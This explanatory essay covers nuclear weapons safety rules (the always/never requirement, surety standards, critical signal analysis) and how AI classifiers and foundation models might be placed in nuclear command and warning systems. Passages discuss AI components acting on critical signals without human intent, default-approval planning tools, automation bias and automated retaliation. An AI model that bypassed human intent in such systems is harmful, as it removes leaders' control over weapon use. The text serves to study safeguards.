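# Nuclear weapons safety engineering as a framework for introducing AI

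## What "always" and "never" require

Nuclear weapons safety engineering is the work of designing weapons, and the equipment and rules around them, so that a nuclear explosion happens only when a government has properly ordered one. In the United States it is part of surety, a field that also covers the security and use control of nuclear weapons. Engineers, officers and inspectors have developed that field over some seventy years. Armed forces now want artificial intelligence in the systems around the weapons, and anyone who installs an AI component there, or later assesses it, starts from rules written for switches, wiring and ordinary software. Most of the published rules are American, because the United States has released far more of its own than countries such as Russia and China have.

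The rules are based on the always/never requirement, which says that a weapon must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, traces the requirement to the years after the Second World War, when policymakers had decided to rely heavily on nuclear weapons as a deterrent. They wanted weapons that would work whenever called upon but would not go off through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice.

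The political scientist Scott Sagan used the phrase "always/never dilemma" in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and credited it to another political scientist, Peter Feaver. Sandia later used the two words as the title of a documentary film, finished in 2010. Sagan's passage, which Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, is still a good account of how demanding the "always" half is. Political leaders wanted the military to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States struck first or had just absorbed a nuclear attack. They also wanted no serious accident and no unauthorized use, ever. Sagan concluded that the commands "have been asked to do the impossible", and that they still did better than anyone should have expected.

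### Why the two halves conflict

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a weapon has one lock between its power supply and its detonators. The lock sticks shut on one proper order in 1,000, and it gives way in one accident in 1,000. With three such locks in a row, all three must give way before an accident can set the weapon off. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. But any one stuck lock blocks a proper order, so the weapon now fails on about three orders in 1,000 instead of one.

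Redundancy makes "always" easier to achieve and "never" harder. If a launch order can travel over three radio links, it will almost certainly arrive, but a forged or garbled order can also arrive over any of the three. Specialists call the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control, and much of the engineering aims to improve one without weakening the other too much.

On those made-up figures, the trade looks good, since a slight loss of reliability makes the weapon a million times safer. Real trades have been harder, because safety measures often add weight or take time. In the 1980s, safety experts wanted the warhead for the Trident II submarine missile to use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort* (Burr, 2014) recounts how the Navy overruled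 them. The safer explosive was heavier, so the missile would have lost range or carried fewer warheads.

The safeguards for "never" were sometimes alarmingly weak. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an air base in West Germany where German fighter-bombers were loaded with American nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the American sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The sentry was not sure, and Agnew told him to shoot the bombs. Worries of this kind led the Kennedy administration to order coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for the weapons in Europe. Missiles in the United States got locks later. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Burr that the Minuteman force had no locking codes until 1977. Blair thought that through many decades of the Cold War and after it, practice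 for the most destructive American forces had leaned "much more strongly toward always".

### The four surety standards

The Department of Defense has put the "never" half into four standards. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), repeats them in nearly the same words that the Department of Defense used in *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), an older safety manual. In plain terms:

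1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has to jettison, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon without a war order or a direction from competent authority.
3. No weapon may go through any of those steps by mistake, either in normal conditions or in a credible accident.
4. Weapons must have adequate security.

Each standard calls for "positive measures", a broad term that takes in design features, safety rules, procedures, guards and coded systems. ("Positive" means active here. It has nothing to do with positive control.)

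The Department of Defense defines "preventing" an event as minimizing its possibility, and says that this gives no absolute assurance. "Never" therefore means a very small probability, and someone has to choose the number. One such number underlies the first standard. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonating its high explosive at any single point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. The U.S. Air Force grades nuclear accidents on a scale of lifetime probabilities from one in ten to one in a trillion. Its ordinary risk categories stop at "high", so it added three more for nuclear use, the worst of which is "existential".

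The distinction between normal and abnormal environments resolves much of the conflict between "always" and "never". Normal environments are the storage, transport and combat conditions that planners expect, and a weapon must stay fully reliable in them. Abnormal environments are accidents such as fires, crashes and lightning strikes, in which nobody expects the weapon to stay fully reliable. "Never" therefore applies in both environments, but "always" applies only in normal ones. A designer may let a fire permanently disable a bomb, and good designers make sure that it does.

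All four standards concern "never". "Always" comes in through the second standard's exception for war orders and through the recurring qualifier "consistent with operational requirements", which the U.S. Air Force attaches to its goal of maximum surety. Those requirements come from other documents, including the military characteristics that the Department of Defense issues for each weapon, so the safety standards alone don't fully cover what "always" requires.

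### From order to detonation

Several steps separate a political decision from an explosion, and much of the safety case depends on keeping those steps apart. The steps that ready a weapon for use are called its critical functions. The U.S. Air Force lists them as authorizing, prearming, launching, releasing, arming and targeting. The Department of Defense defines prearming as configuring the weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that ends in a detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system. Launching means a missile leaves its site, and releasing means a bomb or missile leaves an aircraft. The details differ by weapon, and the government keeps many of them secret, but the outline is public.

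Take first the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile.

- **Authorize.** The president gives the order. Staff at a military command center confirm the president's identity and send the forces a short coded order, the emergency action message. In an underground launch control center two officers decode it and compare it with sealed codes from a safe that neither of them can open alone.
- **Launch.** The two officers unlock the missiles with a code from the order and turn their launch switches together. Normally a second pair, in another launch center, must send the same command before a missile flies. This is the last thing any human does. Nobody can recall the missile.
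- **Prearm.** The missile's own electronics pass the warhead a coded signal during flight. The signal stands for the human decision that the crews have already made.
- **Arm.** Sensors respond to the forces of a real missile flight, which a warhead in a truck or a burning building would not undergo.
- **Detonate.** The fuze triggers at a set height or on impact, and the firing system sends a burst of electrical energy to the detonators.

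A B61 bomb on a B-2 bomber reaches the same end by a different division of labor.

- **Authorize.** The order comes from the president by the same route, and the two pilots authenticate it. The bomb also has a PAL, so without a code from higher authority the crew cannot arm it.
- **Prearm.** The crew does this from the cockpit, through equipment that monitors the bomb and sends it commands.
- **Release.** The crew consents to the drop, and the aircraft's computers work out the moment and let the bomb go.
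- **Arm.** Devices in the bomb respond to the separation from the aircraft and to the conditions of a real fall.
- **Detonate.** The fuze triggers at the height or delay that the crew has selected.

The bomber crew thus stays involved until shortly before the explosion, while the missile crew's part ends about half an hour earlier. In both weapons, people act early in the sequence and deliberately simple hardware finishes it. At several points, a message or an action has to convey human intent to the machinery, as the crews' launch commands and the prearming signal do. These messages and actions are critical signals, and the rules give them extra protection.

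### Safeguards and the command system

Devices, software and people all safeguard the sequence. Devices, such as PALs and strong links, are the most trusted. Strong links block energy from the firing system until they receive a specific signal. Software now runs much of the equipment that monitors, aims and launches weapons, and by 1996 the Department of Defense required it to be certified, along with hardware and firmware. People work under rules about who may be near a weapon, who may touch it and how many must be present. They also follow surety procedures that the U.S. Air Force wants performed exactly as written, though one of its stated goals is to put as much of the safety as possible into the design so that crews have fewer such steps to carry out.

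Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, radio links and people that warns leaders of an attack, lets them confer, and carries their orders to the forces. It has its own version of the weapons' always/never requirement. It must get a real order through even after an attack has destroyed part of the network, and it must never produce a false one. Its warning sensors must detect a real launch without reporting one that did not happen. The United States is modernizing NC3, which is the main reason the question of AI has become practical.

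### Three kinds of automation

"AI in NC3" can mean very different machines. A single task, deciding whether a radar track is a missile, shows the differences.

The oldest approach is fixed rule-based automation. An engineer writes the conditions, say a speed above one value and a climb steeper than another, and the computer flags any track that meets them. An inspector can read every rule, and a person chose each one, though the rules may be bad and the code may have bugs. Nuclear systems have used this kind of automation for decades.

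Nobody writes the rule for a trained classifier. Engineers collect past tracks and label each one as a missile or something else. A training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers match the labels. The finished classifier takes a fixed set of inputs and returns one of a few answers, usually with a score for how likely it is. Its developers can freeze it, so that it stops changing, and count its mistakes on tracks that were not used in training. But they usually cannot point to a line of code that explains a particular mistake.

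Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and users then adapt them to a task with further training or just written instructions. Such a model could take the radar track, an intelligence report and a commander's question, and write a paragraph in reply. Its open-ended inputs and outputs make it useful, but they also mean there is no short list of right answers to test it against. Rewording a question can change the answer. The same model may also serve many offices at once, and its developer is usually a private company with mostly civilian customers.

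Classifiers and foundation models are both learned components, meaning their behavior comes from training on data and not from written instructions. A foundation model can do a classifier's job, and ordinary code often surrounds either one and limits what reaches the next step. Because real products mix these kinds of components, anyone categorizing a product has to categorize each part separately.

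### What is planned or proposed as of late 2026

The Pentagon puts most of its AI effort into non-nuclear uses. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that AI for nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, but they noted that work continues on AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

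The most concrete plans involve warning data. Existing early-warning systems are semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the sensor data. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software acts as a classifier, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi also describes two proposed uses. One would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and the other would look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate a broken sensor rather than an attack.

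A more ambitious project opened to bidders in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software must combine live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and show results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. It should issue alerts with confidence scores. Those alerts may go to a human analyst, a human-supervised process or an automated one, and the software must also feed automated command-and-control systems directly. The project is for missile defense and space threats, not nuclear command itself, but it bears on nuclear warning because the two missions share some satellites and radars. The mixture of inputs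 suggests that bidders will offer classifiers and foundation models together, though the Pentagon specified only the performance it wants, not the kind of model.

The clearest official statement on decision support and planning comes from Admiral Richard Correll, head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear arsenal. In an August 2026 speech, Correll said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving leaders more warning, and that at the strategic level it can supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems that model missions quickly. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also reports Correll saying that AI will not replace humans in key decisions. That matches the broader commitment to human control of nuclear weapons that China and the United States both endorsed in November 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a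 regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026), Correll also warned that adversaries could use AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines", leaving leaders less time to choose.

Official statements about using AI for maintenance or code writing on nuclear systems specifically are hard to find. Correll listed logistics among the fields in which the first country to use AI fully and responsibly would gain a large advantage, which is about the closest public statement on maintenance. A classifier could predict which missile part will fail next, and a language model could draft the software for a test set. GovCIO Media reports that nearly two million people already use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. A programmer or maintenance planner among them could bring a foundation model into nuclear work without anyone having started a nuclear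 AI program.

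## Deciding which requirement the AI component serves

Whoever proposes an AI component for a nuclear system should first write down what it is for, which half of the always/never requirement it helps, and which half it weakens. "Better missile warning" is too vague, because a change that catches more real attacks usually also produces more false alarms.

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Peter Feaver (2017) explained the trade-off between "always" and "never" to a U.S. Senate committee. An arsenal deters only if enemies believe it will still work after the worst they can do to it. If a clever first strike could make it unusable, they have a reason to launch one early in any crisis. Feaver therefore distinguishes failing safe from failing "impotent", which leaves a country with no nuclear response and so undermines deterrence. The case for "never" is that a single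 unintended detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

According to the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, each country settles Feaver's problem by how it balances positive control, which serves "always", and negative control, which serves "never". Some countries may shift that balance as a crisis unfolds.

Feaver's example of the trade is pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. President Eisenhower did this in 1957 for cases in which there was no time to reach the president, according to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Pre-delegation costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that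 could survive any attack, and it prevents an enemy from disarming the country by killing its leaders.

Under pre-delegation, a commander who may have to act with all communications cut needs everything that goes into a valid launch order, and no coded lock can be allowed to stop them. Crews further down the chain would be unable to tell an authorized order from an unauthorized one. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third requirement alongside "always" and "never", and they conclude that pre-delegation strengthens "always" but weakens the other two. Much the same objection applies to a machine with standing permission to act when people can't.

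### Silence means stop

One bomber rule served both requirements. In 1958 the Air Force worried that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (Joint Chiefs of Staff) attributes this risk to poor early warning, slow decisions and the lack of authority to launch the alert force. Sending the bombers up at the first sign of attack would save them, but first signs are often wrong. The Air Force therefore proposed "Fail Safe", which let the bombers take off with an assurance that they would not continue to their targets unless someone specifically told them to.

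Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure to the public. When unidentified shapes appeared on American radar, SAC's commander or a deputy picked a war plan and sent it to as many as 70 bases. Crews took off toward a "Fail Safe point", which differed for every mission, and turned back there unless they received an explicit order to continue to their targets. Later in 1958, in a trial called Head Start, SAC kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock for three months. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the crews received frequent radio messages that needed no reply, and only one special form of the message would have committed them to combat.

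This is the positive-control procedure, and despite its name, much of its value lies in negative control. The bombers don't attack if the radio fails or a general hesitates. But an enemy can also stop the attack by jamming the radio, so the force could fail impotent. The procedure also needs a vehicle that can turn around. A Minuteman missile can't, so its safeguards have to act before launch.

American rules for weapon software still follow the same principle. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) starts from the premise that every critical signal originates with human intent. Designers "should avoid" any system in which a person must act to prevent such a signal, and the example given is one that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch. That wording is advice and falls short of a ban. Several related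 rules are binding:

- A single human action must be enough to withdraw intent. The software then cancels the signals it has issued and returns to its earlier state, at any point up to launch or release.
- The final, irreversible signal requires two distinct human affirmations that nobody could make by accident. Earlier deliberate steps, such as authorizing and prearming, can count as the two.
- If an unrecoverable failure occurs, the software must treat it as a withdrawal of intent.
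- Commands that make the weapon safe take priority over all other messages.

So it takes two deliberate acts to go ahead and one to stop, and a breakdown counts as a stop.

An AI planning tool might draft new targeting orders and send them after 60 seconds unless an officer objects. Its makers could truthfully claim that a human supervises it, but an officer who was looking at another screen would approve a change of targets by default. The tool should instead hold every draft until the officer sends it. This would add some delay, and anyone who thinks the delay is unacceptable should have to make that case openly.

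Silence is harder to interpret in a warning system, because a crashed classifier produces no missile alerts and neither does a working one on a quiet day. A warning component therefore has to keep confirming that it is working, and operators should treat a missing confirmation as a fault, not as evidence of peace or of an attack. The Department of the Air Force similarly requires systems to treat a program as having failed to load until they receive confirmation that it loaded.

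### Sorting AI uses by their effect

The table sorts five uses by how they affect each half of the requirement and by what happens if the component stops working unnoticed.

| Use | "Always" | "Never" | If the component goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster warning | Helps, by giving forces and leaders more minutes | Depends on accuracy and on how leaders use the minutes | A real attack may go unreported |
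| Resilient communications | Helps real orders get through damage | Hurts, unless every route checks the sender | Messages depend on the surviving links |
| Automated retaliation | Helps, since killing the leaders no longer prevents a response | Hurts badly | Retaliation may fail just when leaders rely on it |
| Anomaly detection | Hurts if it explains away a real attack | Helps expose false alarms | Operators lose a check they think they have |
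| Veto-only checks | Hurts when a wrong veto blocks a real order | Helps | Designers must choose whether orders pass or stop |

Faster warning is the hardest to classify. Feaver thinks the best reforms give the president and advisers more time to decide, and an accurate classifier could do that. But if planners know the alert will come two minutes sooner, they can also schedule the decision two minutes sooner, which leaves no extra time to think. The statement of purpose should specify whether the extra minutes are for deliberation or for an earlier decision.

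It should also record where the training data came from, since no one has real data on a large nuclear attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

Past false alarms suggest that anomaly detection would serve "never" in some cases but not others. War on the Rocks, a defense website, recounts how a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a warning of 220 submarine-launched missiles. Software that compared the count on the screen with the raw sensor readings might well have caught that error. In November 1979, though, someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*,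 argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Recognizing the error took someone who could look beyond that data. Much would depend on where the AI got its inputs, however, since a component with its own connection to the radars might have noticed that they showed nothing.

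Better communications can serve both requirements if receivers check who is sending. These communications make jamming less likely to leave a force unable to use its weapons, and they weaken the case for pre-delegating launch authority.

Automated retaliation has a precedent in the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. This reverses the bombers' rule, because losing contact with the leadership moved the system closer to launch. The system was only semi-automatic, since a person still had to act. Feaver points out that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of strategic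 leaders judged the idea "foolhardy in the extreme".

A veto-only check can stop an action but never start one, which may justify lighter scrutiny. It still threatens the "always" requirement, that weapons work whenever their use is authorized. If a crashed checker blocks every order, an enemy who can crash it can disable the whole force. If orders pass whenever the checker is down, a crash removes the protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

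### What a lower threshold buys

An alert classifier raises an alarm when an event's score passes a threshold. Whoever sets that threshold decides how much the system favors the "always" requirement over the "never" requirement.

In an invented example, sensors detect 10,000 harmless events a year, such as test flights, satellite launches and glints of sunlight. Harmless events have an average score of 0, and real attacks have an average score of 5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and an attack counts as a single event.

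| Threshold | Attacks missed per 1,000 | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 159 | 0.3 | 1 in 380 |
| 3 | 23 | 13.5 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 228 | 1 in 228,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 cuts missed attacks by a factor of about 17 and multiplies false alarms by the same factor. A contractor could truthfully advertise the first result without mentioning the second. Even at the strictest setting, nearly every alarm is false because real attacks are so rare.

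The gain for "always" may not last either. At 228 false alarms a year, the crew faces more than four a week, and people stop believing alarms that are false so often. If the crew wrongly dismisses 5% of real alarms, the whole system misses about 51 attacks in 1,000, more than twice as many as a fully attentive crew would miss with the threshold at 3.

A better classifier can reduce misses without adding false alarms. If developers can raise the average score of real attacks from 5 to 6, then at a threshold of 3 the misses fall to 1.4 per 1,000 while false alarms stay at 13.5 a year. Anyone judging a claimed improvement should check both error rates, because one alone can't show whether the developers built a better classifier or just moved the threshold.

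A useful statement of purpose might read: "This component serves the 'always' requirement by flagging possible launches for an analyst. It misses about 23 attacks in 1,000 and raises about 14 false alarms a year. The analyst checks each alarm against a separate sensor before passing it on." Whether those rates are acceptable is a separate decision, but stating them lets people debate it.

### AI as a safeguard

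Lin makes the best-developed case that AI could strengthen surety itself, by controlling who gets near the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) continuously evaluates people in nuclear jobs for problems such as debt, crime, drug misuse and security violations. This involves a great deal of information, and Lin proposes that AI flag the worrying items for people to review. AI could also help confirm the identity of people entering, for instance by recognizing how they walk.

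Lin offers six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes are cheap.
- Companies already do something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to check it against.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Independent safeguards can limit the damage from a failure.

Predictive maintenance does well on this list, but the personnel monitor does less well. Lin warns that AI is a poor fit for subjective judgments such as determining intent, and deciding whether a sergeant with debts is becoming unreliable looks very much like such a judgment.

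Rarity causes trouble here too. Suppose that 10 people out of 10,000 are real risks, and that the monitor catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. Reviewers then get about 209 names, of which nine matter. That is tolerable because reviewers can spend weeks on a file, whereas a missile warning allows only minutes. An officer who knows that software is reading the records may also put off seeing a counselor, and that harm is harder to measure. Gait recognition serves "never" by keeping intruders out, but it could also lock out a launch officer who sprains an ankle during a crisis. The door therefore needs a backup method, which an intruder will target.

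Lin recommends a use of AI more strongly the more of the six conditions it meets, but concedes that the conditions have no common scale. This is a weakness, because a component that meets five conditions and fails the one about the consequences of mistakes may still be a terrible idea. The list is better for finding problems than for scoring a proposed use.

Lin sets a stricter standard for human control than most official policy does. In one of Lin's examples, automated systems process the sensor data and give the leader a confident recommendation. The leader makes the decision, which satisfies a promise to keep a human "in the loop". But the leader knows only what the AI has supplied, and people tend to defer to computers (automation bias).

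### Threats that launch themselves

Some governments may want a weaker "never" requirement. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out invites devastating retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether giving the launch decision to a computer has the same effect.

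Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. They all first saw a vague public warning from Vladimir Putin against NATO using missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Russia's leadership kept control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should act anyway.

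The participants were 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Each member of the public saw one explicit version, while the MPs saw both in random order.

In the first public sample, 35% thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher still when a computer would decide. With automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% without it. The second sample read milder wording that did not state explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

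Automation had less effect on the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use, which were nearly the same under human control (38.5%) and automation (39.1%). Yet the MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that they expected voters to be more forgiving if they backed down from a machine. The experiment tested neither explanation. MPs are the respondents closest to real decisions, but their result is the least certain, since the shift was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

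A more practical objection is that respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas real governments would have to guess. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that no country would share the source code to prove its claim, and that a country could bluff to get the benefit without the danger. It replies that a threat can work without anyone being certain of it, which is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the level of certainty. A survey also can't show what a cabinet would do with missiles in the air. The experiments do establish a possible motive for automating launch that has nothing to do with surviving a first strike.

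Defenders of automated retaliation, such as the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, base their case on survival instead. They argue that new weapons leave too little time for a human response, and that the United States may need its own automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend making forces better able to survive an attack, which would remove much of the reason to automate, and they advise NATO countries against automating launch at all. If the automated trigger were as good as the imaginary classifier in the threshold example at its strictest setting, it would launch by mistake about once every three years.

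## Keeping machine learning out of the signals that arm and launch

Once a learned component has a written purpose, someone has to decide where in the system it may be placed. The Department of the Air Force's manual on weapon software offers a method for this called critical signal analysis. It sorts components by what they can do to a critical signal, regardless of how they are built, so an assessor can use it on a neural network as well as on a radio relay.

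The public edition of the manual dates from 2020 and was amended in 2022. Specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite it and expected to publish the new version later that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). No new edition appears to be public as of December 2026, so anyone doing a real analysis would need to ask the Air Force Safety Center which text is in force.

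### Tracing a signal to the weapon

The office that manages a weapon system must map the path of every critical signal from human intent to the critical function. It lists each component on the path, works out how each could affect the signal, and records what protects the signal. "Human intent" here means only the action of an authorized person, such as turning a switch, and not the thinking behind it.

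Besides the signals that authorize, prearm, arm, launch and release, the manual includes two less obvious ones. Navigation validation covers the target data and a location check that must succeed before the fuze can work. The safing command returns the weapon to a harmless state.

A component has an impact on a critical signal if either of these is true:

- It has "the designed ability to assign semantic meaning" to the signal, or in plain words, it understands what the signal means.
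- It can alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the weapon from returning to a safe state. This doesn't apply if the receiver can verify that the message is intact, valid and from the right source.

Software with such an impact is "nuclear critical" and should get the strictest independent review, which includes a search for sabotage.

In a made-up missile system, two officers enter an unlock code and turn their launch switches. Their commands then pass through four pieces of equipment.

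| Component | Understands the command? | Can alter it undetected? | Nuclear critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that reads the code and the switches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Launch-control computer that checks and encrypts the commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network relay that passes the encrypted commands on | No | No | No |
| Missile computer that decrypts the commands and acts on them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

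The manual's example of a harmless component, a device that converts an encrypted prearm signal from one digital format to another, is much like the relay. The device may sit on the only route to the weapon, but without the key it can't read the signal or turn it into a different valid one.

Hiding the message is not enough, because some ciphers let an attacker flip chosen bits without being able to read them. The missile therefore needs a way to detect tampering, such as an authentication tag, which is a number computed from the message and a secret key. With a 128-bit tag, a randomly altered message would be accepted about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Each message also needs a counter or a time stamp, because a faulty relay could store a genuine command and send it again a week later.

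Encryption doesn't stop a relay from losing messages. The manual treats the loss of a launch command as a reliability problem, because a missile that doesn't launch is safe. Losing a safing command is a safety problem, and software that can keep one from getting through is nuclear critical even if it can't read the command. To limit the danger, the manual suggests placing a small device in front of the critical function to switch it off when regular "keep alive" messages stop arriving. If the relay fails, the weapon then becomes safe, but an enemy can exploit this by jamming the messages, as with the bombers that turned back without an order.

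The word "designed" in the manual's definition of understanding doesn't fit learned components well. Ordinary software interprets only what a programmer wrote it to interpret. Nobody designs a language model to read prearm signals, but a model that relayed them unencrypted might infer their meaning from the surrounding traffic. It is safer to assume that a learned component understands anything it can read. It should therefore never receive a critical signal unencrypted and should not run on a machine that holds the keys.

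Even a component that never handles the arming or launch signals can fall under the strictest review if it shares memory with nuclear critical software, because a fault in one program could overwrite the other. Putting the two on separate cores of one chip usually doesn't help, since the cores generally share memory. Even a model that only summarizes maintenance logs would need its own processor or a strictly separated block of memory.

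### Two exemptions

Target data is a critical signal, yet the manual requires no nuclear safety certification for aircraft mission planning software, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. Whatever coordinates the software produces, they have no effect until a person enters them.

This reasoning depends on what "entering" involves. An officer who types in one set of coordinates from a printed plan has a fair chance of noticing a target in the wrong country. Loading a file of 60 targets, all chosen by a model, arguably meets the same condition, but the officer may not have checked any of them. When human planners and ordinary software prepared the file, other people had at least looked at the targets. A program office that wants to use the exemption for an AI planner should show that the officer examines each target.

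The other exemption is for components that supply navigation data. Their software normally needs an independent check, but not if the data can only stop a critical signal, particularly launch or release, and plays no part in navigation validation. The program office should still document its reasons. Like any veto-only check, such a component can block a proper launch. The manual deals with reliability mainly where it affects the return to a safe state, so someone else has to count the proper launches that would be lost.

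### One learned component in four places

Suppose that engineers want to add a learned component to the made-up missile system and are considering four places for it.

In the planning office, a machine learning tool would suggest targets for officers to accept or reject. It would touch no critical signal, so it may be used there if a person enters every target. But the written exemption is for aircraft, so the program office would need the Safety Center's agreement to apply the same logic to a missile. A tool that wrote its targets directly to the missile would not be allowed, because it would create a critical signal with no human intent behind it.

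In the network relay, machine learning would choose the fastest route for encrypted traffic. This is acceptable if the missile can detect tampering and the keep-alive device is in place. Software written specially for the weapon system still gets a less strict independent check, even if it only passes signals along. Adding a neural network to remove noise from radio signals would change this assessment, because the network might also fill in the missing parts of a garbled code. The manual forbids software from repairing prearm signals or authorization codes except by "mathematically deterministic" error correction, and its examples are standard methods whose limits engineers can calculate. A contractor could argue that a frozen network is deterministic too, because the same input always gives the same output, but a network trained on valid codes might turn static into a valid code.

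A machine learning model in the launch-control computer would judge whether the officers' code and switch movements are genuine. It could then interpret and alter the command, so it should not be used there. The strictest review could in theory still approve it, but several other rules would make approval difficult. The lowest-level code that starts or passes on a critical signal must have a single purpose, and reviewers should be able to read the source. Software must also be unable to change its own instructions. The manual defines software to include parameter and data files that affect how the weapon operates. This seems to cover a model's trained weights, which would rule out any model that keeps learning in service. If engineers think a model could help spot forged commands, it could monitor the timing and origin of encrypted traffic over a one-way link and warn the officers on a separate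 screen, while ordinary code still checks whether commands are genuine.

On the missile, the model would check the navigation readings before launch and block the launch if they looked wrong. It qualifies for the navigation exemption, so it is allowed on two conditions. It must stay out of the memory that the missile's critical software uses, and nothing else may use its output to confirm the weapon's position or target. The second condition is easy to break by accident. For example, a later upgrade might feed the model's position estimate into the guidance system because it is the most accurate one available, and the exemption would then lapse.

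### What happens before the human acts

All four verdicts take the human act as given and don't cover what led to it. Suppose a classifier mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and the president believes the warning and orders a strike. The order is genuine, so the officers authenticate it. The relay carries it intact, and the missile computer verifies the commands. A critical signal analysis would find no fault, because every component on the path worked as designed.

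Applying the manual's two tests upstream wouldn't fix this. A warning classifier interprets data, so it would always count as understanding what it handles, and no authentication tag can prove that its interpretation is right. The tests would make every classifier nuclear critical, along with much of the ordinary software that has fed warning centers for decades. Upstream, a person has to verify the interpretation, and an assessor can at least ask whether that person has any evidence that did not come through the same model.

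*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) makes the fullest case for looking at AI in the systems that feed into nuclear decisions. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, separates nuclear command and control (NC2) from NC3. NC2 is the president's authority over nuclear operations. Its five functions are managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding and directing forces. NC3 is the means of carrying these out. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear decisions is about NC2, but AI can influence those decisions through NC3 or from outside both. The Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. Shanahan is particularly worried that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they see.

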